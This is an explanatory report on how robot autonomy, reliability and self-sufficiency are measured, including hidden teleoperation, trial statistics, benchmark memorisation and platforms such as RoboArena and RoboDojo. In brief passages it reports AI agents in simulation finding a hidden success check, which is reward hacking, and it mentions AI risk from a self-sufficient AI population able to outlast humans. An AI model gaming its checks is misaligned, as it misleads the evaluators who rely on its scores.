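# Measuring progress toward robot autonomy in the physical world, and the milestones that would signal self-sufficiency

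## What do autonomy and self-sufficiency mean for a robot?

A robot is a programmable machine that moves objects, or itself, in the physical world. Industrial arms are fixed in place in a factory cell, where they weld, paint or move parts. Mobile robots travel on wheels, legs, rotors or propellers, and mostly carry goods or inspect things. Humanoids have two arms and usually two legs, and their makers hope to sell them for use in workplaces and homes designed for people. Most of the robots counted are industrial. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), a trade body, reports that a record 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. Makers also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, 117,000 of them for transport and logistics.

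Most of the 5 million industrial robots now at work repeat a path that an engineer has programmed. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, give the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. They use "autonomous" only for systems that perceive their environment, make decisions and act without human control, which excludes the large majority of these robots. The standard definition of an industrial robot covers any automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with three or more axes of movement. It requires none of the abilities in Rivière and Denain's definition, so a machine without cameras can qualify.

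*Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), defines autonomy differently, by how much a robot depends on human assistance to do the task, recover from errors and carry on. By that definition the welding arm looks very autonomous, since it may run for a whole shift without anyone touching it. But people helped beforehand by fixing the position of every part so that the arm would have nothing to decide. The interesting kind of autonomy is working without human help in a job where conditions vary.

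Parcel sorting is such a job. Boxes, padded envelopes and plastic bags come down a belt in no fixed order, and each needs different handling. Figure, an American maker of humanoids, filmed one of its robots doing this work for an hour without a cut. Rivière and Denain describe the robot moving cardboard boxes quickly and roughly, but handling plastic bags more gently and spreading them out so a scanner could read the barcodes. It reached about 95% accuracy at roughly a quarter of an average worker's speed.

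### What controls a current robot

A robot's policy is the program that turns sensor readings into movements. Today it is usually a trained neural network. In a repeating loop, cameras and joint sensors measure the scene and the robot's body, the policy selects an action, a lower-level controller converts the action into motor commands, and new measurements show what changed. Gao and colleagues stress that only the physical effect counts. For example, a gripper can close exactly as commanded and still fail to pick up the parcel.

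Many current policies are vision-language-action models, which Anthropic describes as pretrained policies that map camera images and an instruction directly to a robot arm's motions. Developers first train the network on broad material, such as web images, web text and recordings of many robots (pretraining), then train it further on examples of the task they want (fine-tuning). Rivière and Denain found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a pretrained model, and that the best results on those tasks still need fine-tuning.

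The examples generally come from people. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who devised a set of test tasks for humanoids, described the method in the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Somebody steers the robot through the task hundreds of times, and developers train a model on the recordings. Steering a robot remotely is called teleoperation, and it is slow. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a paper from the group Grid Robotics, cites a well-known public collection of 76,000 recorded movements, about 350 hours, which took 50 people twelve months. Hundreds of examples may not be enough. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of lacing a shoe, and the robot then succeeded 70% of the time, according to Rivière and Denain.

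For several years developers have also used general-purpose AI models to decide what a robot should do next. Rivière and Denain report that Figure had connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this purpose by February 2026. The approach advanced that autumn, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched or beat trained policies on several simulated tests. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes systems in which such a model interprets a request, chooses the next step, calls a trained policy or sends movement targets itself, and checks the result. At the sorting station, such a model might work out that the belt has jammed and choose how to clear it, while a policy still moves the hands. But Anthropic found that a robot policy supervised by a general model did somewhat worse than the same policy alone, though the best supervisors closed most of the gap and helped on tasks the policy could not do at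 all.

Teleoperation is also used to help robots on the job. The humanoid Neo, from the company 1X, costs $20,000. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, when Neo went on sale it could do only basic things by itself, such as opening a door, and for longer chores an employee in California would take over and see through its cameras. Infobae's *Este es el secreto detrás de la supuesta autonomía de los robots* (2026), which summarises an investigation by MIT Technology Review, reports that 1X's founder, Bernt Børnich, confirmed that operators step in when the robot's own control fails or when the customer asks. Børnich presents the early sales as a way to gather the data that will later make operators unnecessary. That is a good reason to teleoperate a robot, but it means that when Neo spends an hour ironing, a person in an office could be controlling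 it.

In testing, a trial is one attempt at one task from a set starting state, such as moving one parcel from belt to scanner. A reset returns the objects and the robot to that state for the next trial. In research laboratories a person often does this, and *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, an essay by a robotics researcher, mentions it as a chore the writer has done many times. An intervention is any human action that the robot needs in order to continue, including freeing a stuck parcel by hand or taking control of the arm remotely.

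### Capability, reliability, autonomy, self-sufficiency

A good demonstration tends to leave viewers with one impression, such as that the robot "can sort parcels". That phrase combines at least four separate properties, and a robot can have some without the others.

Capability means that the robot can do the task at all, so a single success is enough to show it. *Behind the Curtain* (Miller, 2026), an account of a year spent inside a robotics laboratory, describes a humanoid that failed for months to take the cap off a bottle. One night it succeeded, jittering, and the engineers cheered. They were right to celebrate, because nobody can improve a skill that never works. But one success after months of failure gives almost no information about whether the next attempt will succeed.

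A robot's reliability is how often it succeeds under stated conditions. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence averaged about 52% on a set of difficult household tasks, including unlocking a door with a key, while roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse picking robots exceed 99%. Even a 95% success rate would mean frequent errors in parcel handling. A robot that handles 300 parcels an hour would get 15 of them wrong, or one every four minutes.

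What happens after each of those 15 errors depends on the robot's autonomy. A robot that notices the error and picks the parcel up again needs nobody nearby, whereas one that needs a worker to walk over every time leaves that worker little time for other work, even if both robots are equally accurate. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that stows and picks warehouse goods, calls for a person in the rare cases it cannot handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers unaided, but an employee has to bring it to the container. A robot can have either reliability or autonomy without the other. One under skilled remote control may sort nearly every parcel correctly with no autonomy, while one that works alone all night has plenty, even if it drops a tenth of the parcels. Engineers often express the amount of help a robot gets as operating time per intervention. Gao and colleagues point out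 that fewer interventions are not always better, since withholding help that a robot needs can make it unsafe or leave the work unfinished.

Even if the sorting robot improves until it makes no errors in a shift and nobody steps in, it will still run down, wear and break. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026) gives the battery life of humanoids as about 90 minutes to five hours, so somebody must plug the robot in or swap its battery, unless its makers have automated that too. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that over hours of operation motors heat up and voltage sags under load, so the same command can produce a weaker or later movement. When the humanoid in Miller's laboratory failed, a senior engineer predicted from experience that it would need ten hours of continuous repair. Repairs there often took several people and lasted from several days to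 two weeks, and even experienced people made mistakes and had to take the machine apart again.

Self-sufficiency is the ability to do without people for energy, repair and eventually replacement. It is far more demanding than autonomy. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made 72 flights on Mars with nobody steering it, because radio signals take minutes to arrive. Rivière and Denain count it among the robots that have worked in the harshest conditions. Yet nobody could reach it to fix it, and it could not repair itself or build a successor. It would make no sense to expect that of one helicopter, but a robot with a broken arm can rely on a second robot to fit a new one, provided that something also makes the arm. Self-sufficiency is therefore a property of a whole fleet, together with its workshops, power supply and parts factories.

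### What a video can conceal

Most people, and a fair number of investors, encounter robots through short videos. In *Steps Towards Best Practices For Robot Videos*, Rosen, Tellex and Konidaris (2020) set out what these videos should disclose, and took all their bad examples from their own and their collaborators' work.

Playback speed is the easiest thing for makers to state about a robot video, and many do. It matters because robots are slow. Rivière and Denain found footage of bedroom tidying sped up by as much as ten times. In a video of a robot putting earphones into their case, the playback speed varied so much that Rivière and Denain could only estimate the robot's real speed.

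Cuts and retries in demonstration videos hide how reliable a robot is. In one example from Rosen and colleagues, a robot bakes cookies in a sequence of shots. Viewers cannot tell whether the shots come from one trial or many, or how much stirring the editor removed. Another film shows a person stacking cups through a remote-controlled robot in a single unbroken take, but viewers aren't told how many attempts came before it. Even an uncut shot can mislead, because the filmmakers may have chosen it from many attempts. In the laboratory that Miller studied, months of work on the bottle cap became one second of the demonstration video.

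Preparing the scene makes a robot's task easier in ways that a layperson has no reason to notice. A robot at the University of California, Berkeley, positions planks for a simple IKEA shelf, but a person does all the screwing, and the last plank has handles made for the gripper. Cooking robots start with ingredients that someone has already peeled and cut. Rosen and colleagues also include supporting equipment, such as cameras around the room that give the exact position of every object. A parcel robot that depended on such cameras would need them at every station where it worked.

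Leaving out the remote operator is the most serious omission, because the film then seems to show a robot acting on its own when a person is controlling it. Miller watched a speaker at a technology event ask a humanoid for a hug and receive one, while an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled the movement out of sight. At a robot race, four engineers attended one humanoid. Two held a frame to catch it if it fell, and two steered, but the camera operator kept only the robot in the picture. The quality of a robot's movement no longer reveals much about whether a person is controlling it, either. UA.News' *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Chinese maker Unitree showed humanoids copying the punches and somersaults of people in sensor straps with a delay of about 80 milliseconds. Unitree was open about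 the operators, but if it had left them out of the frame, viewers would have had very little evidence that people were controlling the robots.

In *Tips for Making a Good Robot Video*, published by a professional society for roboticists, Ackerman asks makers to state any assistance in the video itself, not in a caption underneath. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from robot makers in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was autonomous, one had partial labels, five gave no indication, and the site could not check the tenth. This is a small sample from a small website, and a label records only what the maker stated, but makers evidently often leave this information out.

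Figure's uncut hour of parcel sorting is much better evidence than any of these clips because it shows the robot's errors along with its successes. But Figure did not show the robot handling other types or sizes of package. An hour is also shorter than the battery life of most humanoids, so the video doesn't show who recharges the robot.

### Who needs the measurements

Buyers need to know a robot's speed, running costs and need for human help to work out whether it will save them money. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* lists cycle times, energy consumption and maintenance costs as areas where humanoids must compete with ordinary automation. Rivière and Denain argue that slowness matters less than one might think because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Longer hours help, but a robot working at a quarter of a worker's speed takes those 20 hours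 to do what the worker does in five. If somebody must also stand nearby to clear jams, the robot may not save any money.

Whether a robot is controlled on board or remotely matters to safety regulators. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid reportedly lost the connection to its remote controller and thrashed about on the floor while staff tried to shut it down (Pulse Nigeria, *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference*, 2026). A robot with onboard control cannot fail this way, though it has other faults. Overstating autonomy is also dangerous, because people stop paying attention. Infobae compares this to Tesla's "Autopilot" driving system, over which a Miami jury awarded $240 million after a fatal crash.

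Labour forecasters have to distinguish jobs that disappear from jobs that move. A robot that sorts parcels by itself replaces a worker, whereas a remotely controlled one may only move the job to another country at a different wage. The start-up Robocurve is building robot tests for the industries where it expects the greatest effect on jobs, so that society can prepare.

People who study risks from advanced AI care most about self-sufficiency. As long as power stations, repair shops and chip factories need human workers, AI systems cannot outlast the people who run them. The researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI population" for AI systems and physical infrastructure that could keep running and copying themselves if all humans died. Parcel sorting, even when accurate, is weak evidence about how near such a population is, and a robot that could replace a worn motor in another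 robot's wrist with nobody standing by would be much stronger evidence.

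## Why is a robot harder to test than a language model?

Testing a language model that writes code takes little more than computing time. The tester gives the model a program with a known bug. The model reads the files, edits them and runs commands, and automated tests check whether the bug is gone. The tester can do this for a thousand bugs at once, in identical copies of the software environment, and repeat everything the next day with a newer model. Almost every step is slower or less certain when the test is for a robot to take the cap off a bottle.

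*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* lists four conditions that make software agents easy to train and test. The agents read and write text, a program can check the outcome, data are plentiful, and environments are easy to copy, reset and replay. All four conditions are weaker for robots. Software agents do worse when even one is weaker. The tasks they can complete by looking at a screen and clicking are 40 to 100 times shorter, measured by how long they take a person, than the software tasks they can complete.

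A coding agent can read every file exactly, but a robot's cameras don't show how heavy a bottle is or how tightly its cap is on. Test writers can also turn decades of bugs and fixes in public code into coding problems with known answers. No comparable archive exists for handling objects, so somebody has to buy the bottles, set up the table and decide what counts as success. Simulators offer much of the convenience of software testing, because testers can copy and reset a simulated bottle like a file. But simulators still model friction, soft materials, liquids and wear imperfectly.

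### Between one trial and the next

After each trial of a robot opening a bottle, someone has to put the cap back on and return the bottle to its place. Testing takes extra time even when the task mostly needs no reset. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) measured how a robot arm spent 51 minutes practising such a task with cubes. Failed attempts took between a fifth and a quarter of the time, depending on the rule for retrying. Returning the arm to its home position and detecting what had happened took another quarter. When the arm knocked cubes out of reach, a single reset by a person took 130 seconds, longer than three ordinary attempts.

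Even a careful reset does not reproduce the starting state exactly. A bottle ends up a few millimetres away or slightly turned, and the light changes during the day. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that results for the same task vary with who sets up the trial. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend starting competing policies from matched positions, mixing up their order and not telling the operator which policy is running.

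Shuffling the test order also matters because the robot changes during the test. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026, not the survey by Gao and colleagues) gives the example of a robot handling laboratory vials that lets a cap slip once its fingers have warmed up. If testers ran one policy in the morning and another in the afternoon, they could blame the second policy for slips caused by warm fingers. Some policies are very sensitive to such changes. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a simulation study of eight vision-language-action models that altered only hardware and set-up, including the camera mounting, calibration and gripper pads. At the most severe setting, average success fell from 93.2% to 50.9%. An ordinary day's wear should have a smaller effect, but it could still change the results while the policy's program stayed the same.

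After each trial, a person or an AI must judge whether the robot succeeded. People can do this well, but they are slow, get tired and disagree with each other. AI judges are cheaper but less dependable. Gao and colleagues describe one that was 99% accurate on first-person videos from its training set and 62% accurate on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. AI judges also tend to report success when the images are ambiguous. Without a force sensor, neither a person nor an AI can tell from video that the gripper squeezed a bottle dangerously hard.

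Testers can't rely on a robot to judge whether it has completed a task. In a study of RoboDojo, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, testers stopped telling the AI models controlling the robot whether they had succeeded. The models then had to decide for themselves when to stop, and the average scores of two systems fell from 83.2 to 63.5 and from 42.0 to 26.1.

A robot's errors can also do lasting damage. If a coding agent deletes the wrong file, the tester can restore a saved copy, but not a smashed bottle or a bent finger. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends, as a minimum, a protocol that keeps an operator at the emergency stop for the whole trial, so even a robot that needs no help occupies a person during testing. Testing dangerous requests in text is safer, but it can overstate how often a model would refuse them when controlling a robot. When researchers put harmful requests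 to six general-purpose AI models, the models refused 72% in text and only 18% when controlling a real robot.

### The world keeps moving while the model computes

A coding agent can think for ten minutes without its files changing. Many robot simulators similarly pause the world while the model computes, which lets slow systems pass tests they would fail in a real kitchen. *RoboClock* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference the pause makes.

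One benchmark has 60 simulated tasks set in laboratories, clinics, homes, factories and games. Some tasks require an action within a set window, such as closing a tap while the water is between two levels. Others start with an unannounced event, such as a motor fault, after which the robot has three seconds to press the emergency stop. The remaining tasks require a steady rate of work, such as supplying a machine with a ball every 12 seconds. Some of the limits come from manuals, rulebooks and published measurements, and many of the others are based on the speed of a scripted controller that could complete the tasks.

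To account for the model's computation time, the simulator saves the scene at the moment of observation and pauses while the model computes. It then restores the saved scene and advances it by the time the computation took, with the robot still following its old commands. The new commands take effect after that. The robot's delay therefore depends on how long the model takes to compute, not on how fast the simulator runs.

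Each system made ten attempts at the easy version of every task. People steering the simulated robot completed all their attempts and were on time in 96%, so the limits were reasonable. The AI systems did far worse:

| System | Completed the task | On time, world paused | On time, world running |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 12.8% | 10.3% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.5% | 18.2% | 8.2% |
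| GPT-6 Astra | 22.8% | 19.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.5% | 13.7% | 1.0% |

π0.5 is a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, which Zhao and colleagues trained on demonstrations of 45 of the tasks. It lost little when the clock ran because it computes quickly, but it never completed any of the 15 tasks left out of its training. The other three are general-purpose models with no training on these tasks. With the world paused GPT-6 Astra was the best of the four, and with the world running it fell well behind π0.5.

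Most of Astra's loss came from computing time. In reruns, its success rate rose from 5.7% to 18.0% as the assumed speed increased from 35 to 3,000 tokens (small pieces of text) per second. Even the load on a company's servers may change the result. Gemini scored 1.0% when Google's service delivered 22 tokens per second and 8.2% at 36.

Zhao and colleagues also ran 360 trials on a real arm, with six models and six tasks. Gemini and Astra put a cube in a box on every attempt, but never within the 12.8 seconds allowed, which was four times as long as a person needs. Across all six tasks, Gemini finished on time in 11.7% of trials and Astra in 10.0%, while the other four models never finished on time. The models ranked in nearly the same order as in simulation. This only modestly supports the simulated scores, because the trials covered few models and tasks, and the models differed in how they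 controlled the robot.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes another simulated test, in which models steered through city streets. On the hardest routes, letting the simulation run while the models decided, instead of pausing it, multiplied collisions by 12.3 and cut the share of routes completed safely from 19.8% to 0.7%. A score from a paused simulation is weak evidence of whether a robot could do the job, though pausing helps show whether a system failed because it decided badly or too late.

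### How much can ten trials show?

Because trials are slow, many papers report only ten or twenty per task. Suppose the robot removes the cap in eight of ten trials. Its estimated success rate is 80%, but a somewhat better or worse robot could easily have produced the same result. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If the experiment were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

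The textbook method takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For eight out of ten this gives 55% to 105%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids the problem by considering each possible true rate in turn and keeping those for which the observed result lies within 1.96 standard errors. With k successes in n trials, an observed rate p = k/n and z = 1.96, its two ends are

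$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If a robot succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate runs from 49% to 94%. The result is compatible with a robot that fails half the time and with one that fails 6% of the time. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives the interval for every possible score out of ten. Even with ten successes, the interval extends down to about 72%.

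Comparing two policies takes many trials. Gao and colleagues calculate that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy, if the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At five minutes per trial and reset, testing both policies takes 59 hours. Testers can reduce this time by checking the results as they come in and stopping once the answer is clear. One such method needed up to 32% fewer trials for the same accuracy.

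Factories and warehouses often need reliability far above 70%. To show that a robot succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, engineers can use zero-failure testing, which *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes as well established in mechanical and electrical engineering. If the robot failed once in a thousand trials on average, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% after about 3,000 trials, so the tester needs that many without a failure. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A robot that succeeds in 20 trials out of 20 could still have a failure rate of 14%.

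To pass this test reliably, a robot must be much better than the target. A robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, and one that succeeds 99.99% of the time would still fail the test about once in four attempts. After one failure, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

The time needed for 3,000 trials depends mostly on how long it takes to reset the task after each one. At five minutes per trial, the bottle cap task would take 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. The arm in *Practice Is Not Free* made an attempt about every 40 seconds, so it would need 33 hours if nothing broke. An automated station that resets and scores its own trials has managed about 850 a day, so it would need three and a half days. A robot sorting 300 parcels an hour would need ten hours, because the belt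 brings the next parcel and nobody has to reset anything.

A software tester with 1,000 copies of the environment could run 3,000 ten-minute problems in half an hour. Astra's simulated episodes in RoboClock averaged $1.58 each with the world paused, so 3,000 would cost about $4,700. But nobody has to stand beside the computers, and after an update the tester can start the same run again. When a robot gets a new policy or a new gripper, testers need 3,000 new successes, which take the same hours of robot time again. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes adding many simulated trials to a few real ones while keeping the confidence interval valid for the real robot.

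These calculations assume that trials are independent and equally likely to fail. Robot trials often are not, because they share a room, an operator and a machine that is slowly wearing out. Three thousand successes in one week on one robot are good evidence about that robot in that room, but much weaker evidence about a hundred copies of it in other buildings.

### Problems that robot tests share with software tests

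Language-model developers have long worried that models learn the test itself. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) cite work showing that most questions in popular question-answering tests had an answer or close paraphrase in the training data. They looked for similar problems in five simulated robot tests. The most popular was LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks on which 79 papers reported results in March 2026 alone.

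A robot policy can score well on the LIBERO benchmark without understanding its written instructions. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model that could not process language and received only a code for each task. It scored between 92.4% and 100% on LIBERO's four parts, and on three of them came within one percentage point of the best published result. *ManipScope* (2026) explains how this is possible. In one part of LIBERO, the object to pick up occupies one of only two positions across all ten tasks, so a policy can learn to link an object's name to a place to reach. A high score alone therefore doesn't show whether a policy is capable or has memorised positions.

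When most systems score above 90%, a test is saturated and differences between their scores mean little. Using published averages, Jiang and colleagues could confirm only 19.8% of claimed records on the LIBERO test as statistically significant improvements. Some of the others may be real, but the papers leave out the detailed results needed to check. Replacement tests also saturate quickly. Policies that had scored above 90% on LIBERO fell to around 50% on a harder version, LIBERO-PRO, but a system built around GPT-6 Astra reached 94.0% on LIBERO-PRO within weeks of the model's release.

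The test set-up, which readers rarely see, can affect results as much as the model does. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that published results for Astra on RoboDojo range from 22% to 85%, in tests that differed in the tools, written guidance and number of steps the model was allowed. Another system's success rate fell from 47.1% to 1.0% when researchers applied RoboDojo's own step limit, because 97 of its 99 successes had come after that limit. Software agents' results also depend on their tools and budgets, so the remedy in both fields is to publish the whole set-up, including any help the system received.

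Robot tests also need maintenance. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers build and maintain them. Maintainers have to replace hidden test cases that may have leaked, check that simulator updates have not changed the scores, keep old versions available and rerun earlier systems for comparison. Automation makes new tasks easy to write, but people must then check that each task is possible and correctly scored. If an AI model writes the tasks, a related model may score well on them because they resemble tasks it would have written.

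Physical tests need a different kind of upkeep from language-model tests. Lai and colleagues describe a picking test that uses a standard IKEA shelf, widely sold objects and printed stencils showing where to put them, so that other laboratories can reproduce it. This makes results comparable, but every developer also knows exactly what to practise on.

### Is a fresh room hard to memorise?

Physical testing ought to have an advantage, because once developers have finished a policy, a tester can take the robot to a kitchen that appears in nobody's training data. A real kitchen also has no files to search, whereas in one simulated study, AI agents read object data that a physical robot could not have had and found the hidden success check within a single session.

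Robots that rely on memorised positions perform much worse when objects move. *PREM* (2026) reports that π0.5 scored 96.9% on standard LIBERO but 25.7% when the objects were in different positions. In a real kitchen, a tester can move objects by hand in a few seconds.

Changing how objects look is a much weaker test than moving them or changing the task. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports that a π0.5 model trained on LIBERO scored 96.0% when the objects looked different, 20.8% when they swapped places and 0.75% when the task changed. Replacing a mug with an unfamiliar one in the same spot might therefore reveal almost nothing. Gao and colleagues also point out that an "unseen" cup may closely resemble cups in the enormous image collections used for pretraining.

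Drawing new starting positions is not enough if they come from the same narrow range. When Jiang and colleagues did this for LIBERO, success rates moved by less than one percentage point. They found a larger effect in CALVIN, another simulated test, whose standard version always puts the blocks in the same places. Moving the blocks elsewhere within the range used in training cut one policy's average from 4.17 to 3.14 completed tasks out of five. The policy had seen such positions before, but developers had been tuning their systems to the standard ones.

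Testing a robot in a new room would not reveal some of its learned habits. Zhao and colleagues trained π0.5 to lift an object out of a bath after 12 seconds, which it did correctly in six of ten attempts. When told to wait 15 seconds, it lifted the object after the same delay as before and failed all ten times. It had learned the timing of the demonstrations, and a tester who changed the kitchen but kept the 12-second instruction could easily have missed this.

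A physical room also stops being a fresh test once developers know about it. Jiang and colleagues showed in simulation how much knowing the test can help. They trained a separate tiny model for each task on 120 demonstrations recorded under conditions very close to those of the official test. Together the models succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, compared with 92 for a much larger general policy. A company could do the same by building a copy of a published test kitchen and training its robot there.

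This advantage depends on the tester, who has to keep the room secret until the policy is final and change the positions, instructions and tasks as well as the furniture. Fresh rooms also make it harder to compare this year's robot with last year's, because one kitchen may be easier than another. The best solution is to run both robots in the same new kitchens, which doubles the number of trials. For estimating how a robot will do in homes generally, ten trials in each of thirty kitchens are more useful than 300 in one, even though moving the robot between kitchens costs more.

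## How are robot policies compared, on real machines and in simulation?

When two policies run in the same kitchen, an observer can tell which did better without knowing how hard the tasks there are. But a buyer can't learn from that comparison how often either robot would succeed at work. To estimate a success rate, researchers have to run set tasks from set starting positions and count the successes. Since 2025, they have built public tests of both kinds, some to compare policies and others to estimate success rates.

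### Blind comparisons in many laboratories

For *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) set up a network of seven universities that compare policies in pairs. All have the same equipment, a Franka arm with a two-finger gripper and several cameras on a movable table, so a policy made for one site can run at any other.

For each comparison, a central server picks two policies at random and sends the evaluator only their network addresses, which hides their identities. The evaluator arranges some objects, types an instruction and runs the first policy. After returning everything as closely as possible to its starting position, the evaluator runs the second. Each policy gets a progress score from 0 to 100, and the evaluator states which one was better and why. The next comparison can use different objects, a different task and a different room.

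The server then has to turn hundreds of separate votes into one ranking. A standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every policy an ability θ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\theta_A-\theta_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference in ability between two policies. Equal policies each win half the time, a difference of 1 means that the better policy wins 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Fitting the model means finding the abilities that make the actual votes most probable. Suppose evaluators preferred A to B in 30 of 40 comparisons, or odds of three to one, and B to C in 40 of 60, or two to one. The model multiplies the odds and predicts that A would beat C by six to one, or 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Evaluators can therefore rank a new policy without comparing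 it with every other policy.

This model assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions, which is false when evaluators choose their own tasks. If a task is trivial or hopeless for both policies, the vote carries almost no information about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore divide the comparisons into T groups. Group t has a difficulty τ and makes up a share ν of all comparisons, and each policy has an offset ψ for being unusually good or bad at that group:

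$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nu_t\;\sigma(\theta_A+\psi_{A,t}-\tau_t)\,\bigl[1-\sigma(\theta_B+\psi_{B,t}-\tau_t)\bigr]$$

The first σ is large when the group is easy for A, and the square bracket is large when the group is hard for B. A group that is easy or impossible for both policies adds very little. The researchers choose only the number of groups, and the fitting procedure estimates the groups from the votes, so nobody has to label the tasks.

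To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies after each of the 612 comparisons, making 4,284 trials. The policies' average progress scores in these trials set the reference order. Rankings based on the votes matched this order more closely than rankings from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check favours RoboArena, because the reference order comes from the same tasks, rooms and evaluators as the votes. The result is still decent evidence that 17 tasks in a few places can be a poor guide to how a general-purpose policy performs elsewhere.

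Votes also capture differences that scores miss, since evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score but preferred the one that moved more swiftly or confidently. But votes only rank policies against each other, so a policy that fails at four tasks in five will top the ranking if its rivals fail more often. It is also hard to work out why a policy lost, because the objects, camera angle and instruction all change between comparisons. Atreya and colleagues did not test what would happen if some evaluators voted dishonestly.

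### Shared robots and fixed starting positions

*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Dexmal and the AI platform Hugging Face, gives users online access to ten robots that always perform the same tasks. Users run their models on their own computers. The model requests camera images over the internet and sends back movements, which the robot carries out in order.

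Yakefu and colleagues found that results depended heavily on who put the objects back between trials. They had three kinds of testers repeat two tasks: people who had recorded the training demonstrations, newcomers who had only read the instructions, and the model's developers. The developers got the best results because they had noticed where on the table the robot handled a box well and kept placing the box there. The newcomers' results were unstable because they sometimes chose a good or bad spot by accident. The team reports that one model's success rate on one task can swing from 0% to 100% between runs. To make the starting scenes consistent, they overlay a photograph of the intended scene on the live camera picture, and the tester moves the objects until the two match.

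Their first test, Table30, has 30 tabletop tasks with ten trials each. The best policy in October 2025, π0.5 fine-tuned separately for each task, succeeded in about 43% of trials. It stacked bowls and turned on a tap every time, but never watered a plant, made a sandwich or pressed three coloured buttons in order.

Averaged across all five entries, the policies succeeded in 42% of trials on simple pick-and-place tasks, 8% on tasks with soft objects such as cloth, and 5% on tasks where the same view can appear at different stages. The last rate is low because these policies act only on the current image, which may look the same before and after the robot presses the first button.

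Hosting the robots but not the models has a serious weakness, as Yakefu and colleagues admit, because they cannot check what is controlling their machines. A user could run a different model from the one named, or have a person steer the robot. The team relies on users' honesty and encourages them to publish their models and code.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added more controls and a human reference. Besides its simulated tasks, it has 18 real ones, six for each of three types of two-armed robot. A rigid frame fixes the positions of the arms, cameras and lights, and testers match the starting scene to a stored picture. Three people score each recording independently, without knowing which policy it shows. Each policy gets ten trials per task, or 180 in total, which took 202 minutes for π0.5. When the team repeated the whole test three times for three policies, the standard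 deviation of the overall success rate was at most 1.3 percentage points, though results on individual tasks varied much more.

By 3 July 2026 the team had tested ten policies on the real robots. π0.5 came first again, but with a success rate of only 12.8%. InternVLA-A1 was second with 7.2%, and the other eight stayed below 5%. Experts who teleoperated the same three robots completed every task on each of them. The failures therefore came from the policies, since the arms and grippers could do everything the tasks required. Each expert had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped record the training data, but that hardly explains a gap of 87 percentage points.

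Nearly half of π0.5's 23 successes came from two tasks, stacking bowls and standing bottles upright. On six of the 18 tasks, including plugging in a charger, hanging up mugs, sweeping up blocks and putting the cap on a pen, no policy succeeded in a combined 100 attempts. Policies often completed part of a task. π0.5 averaged 22.9 out of 100 on a score that gives credit for completed steps. Partial progress rarely turned into success, and Chen and colleagues saw why in the simulated version of the test: when a policy failed to line up a key, it often went ahead with the insertion movement anyway.

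Two careful tests of the same policy can give very different results. Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*, a third-party results page, lists the policy DM0 with a success rate of 37.3% in February 2026, compared with 17.7% for a version of π0.5 trained on many tasks at once. On RoboDojo's real robots, DM0 failed all 180 trials, and its movements were so erratic that testers had to watch it closely. Chen and colleagues trained and connected DM0 themselves, so the zero may reflect their set-up as much as the policy. A public ranking compares particular implementations, so its scores can't distinguish a bad policy from one that was connected to the robot incorrectly.

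### Standard kits and cheap arms

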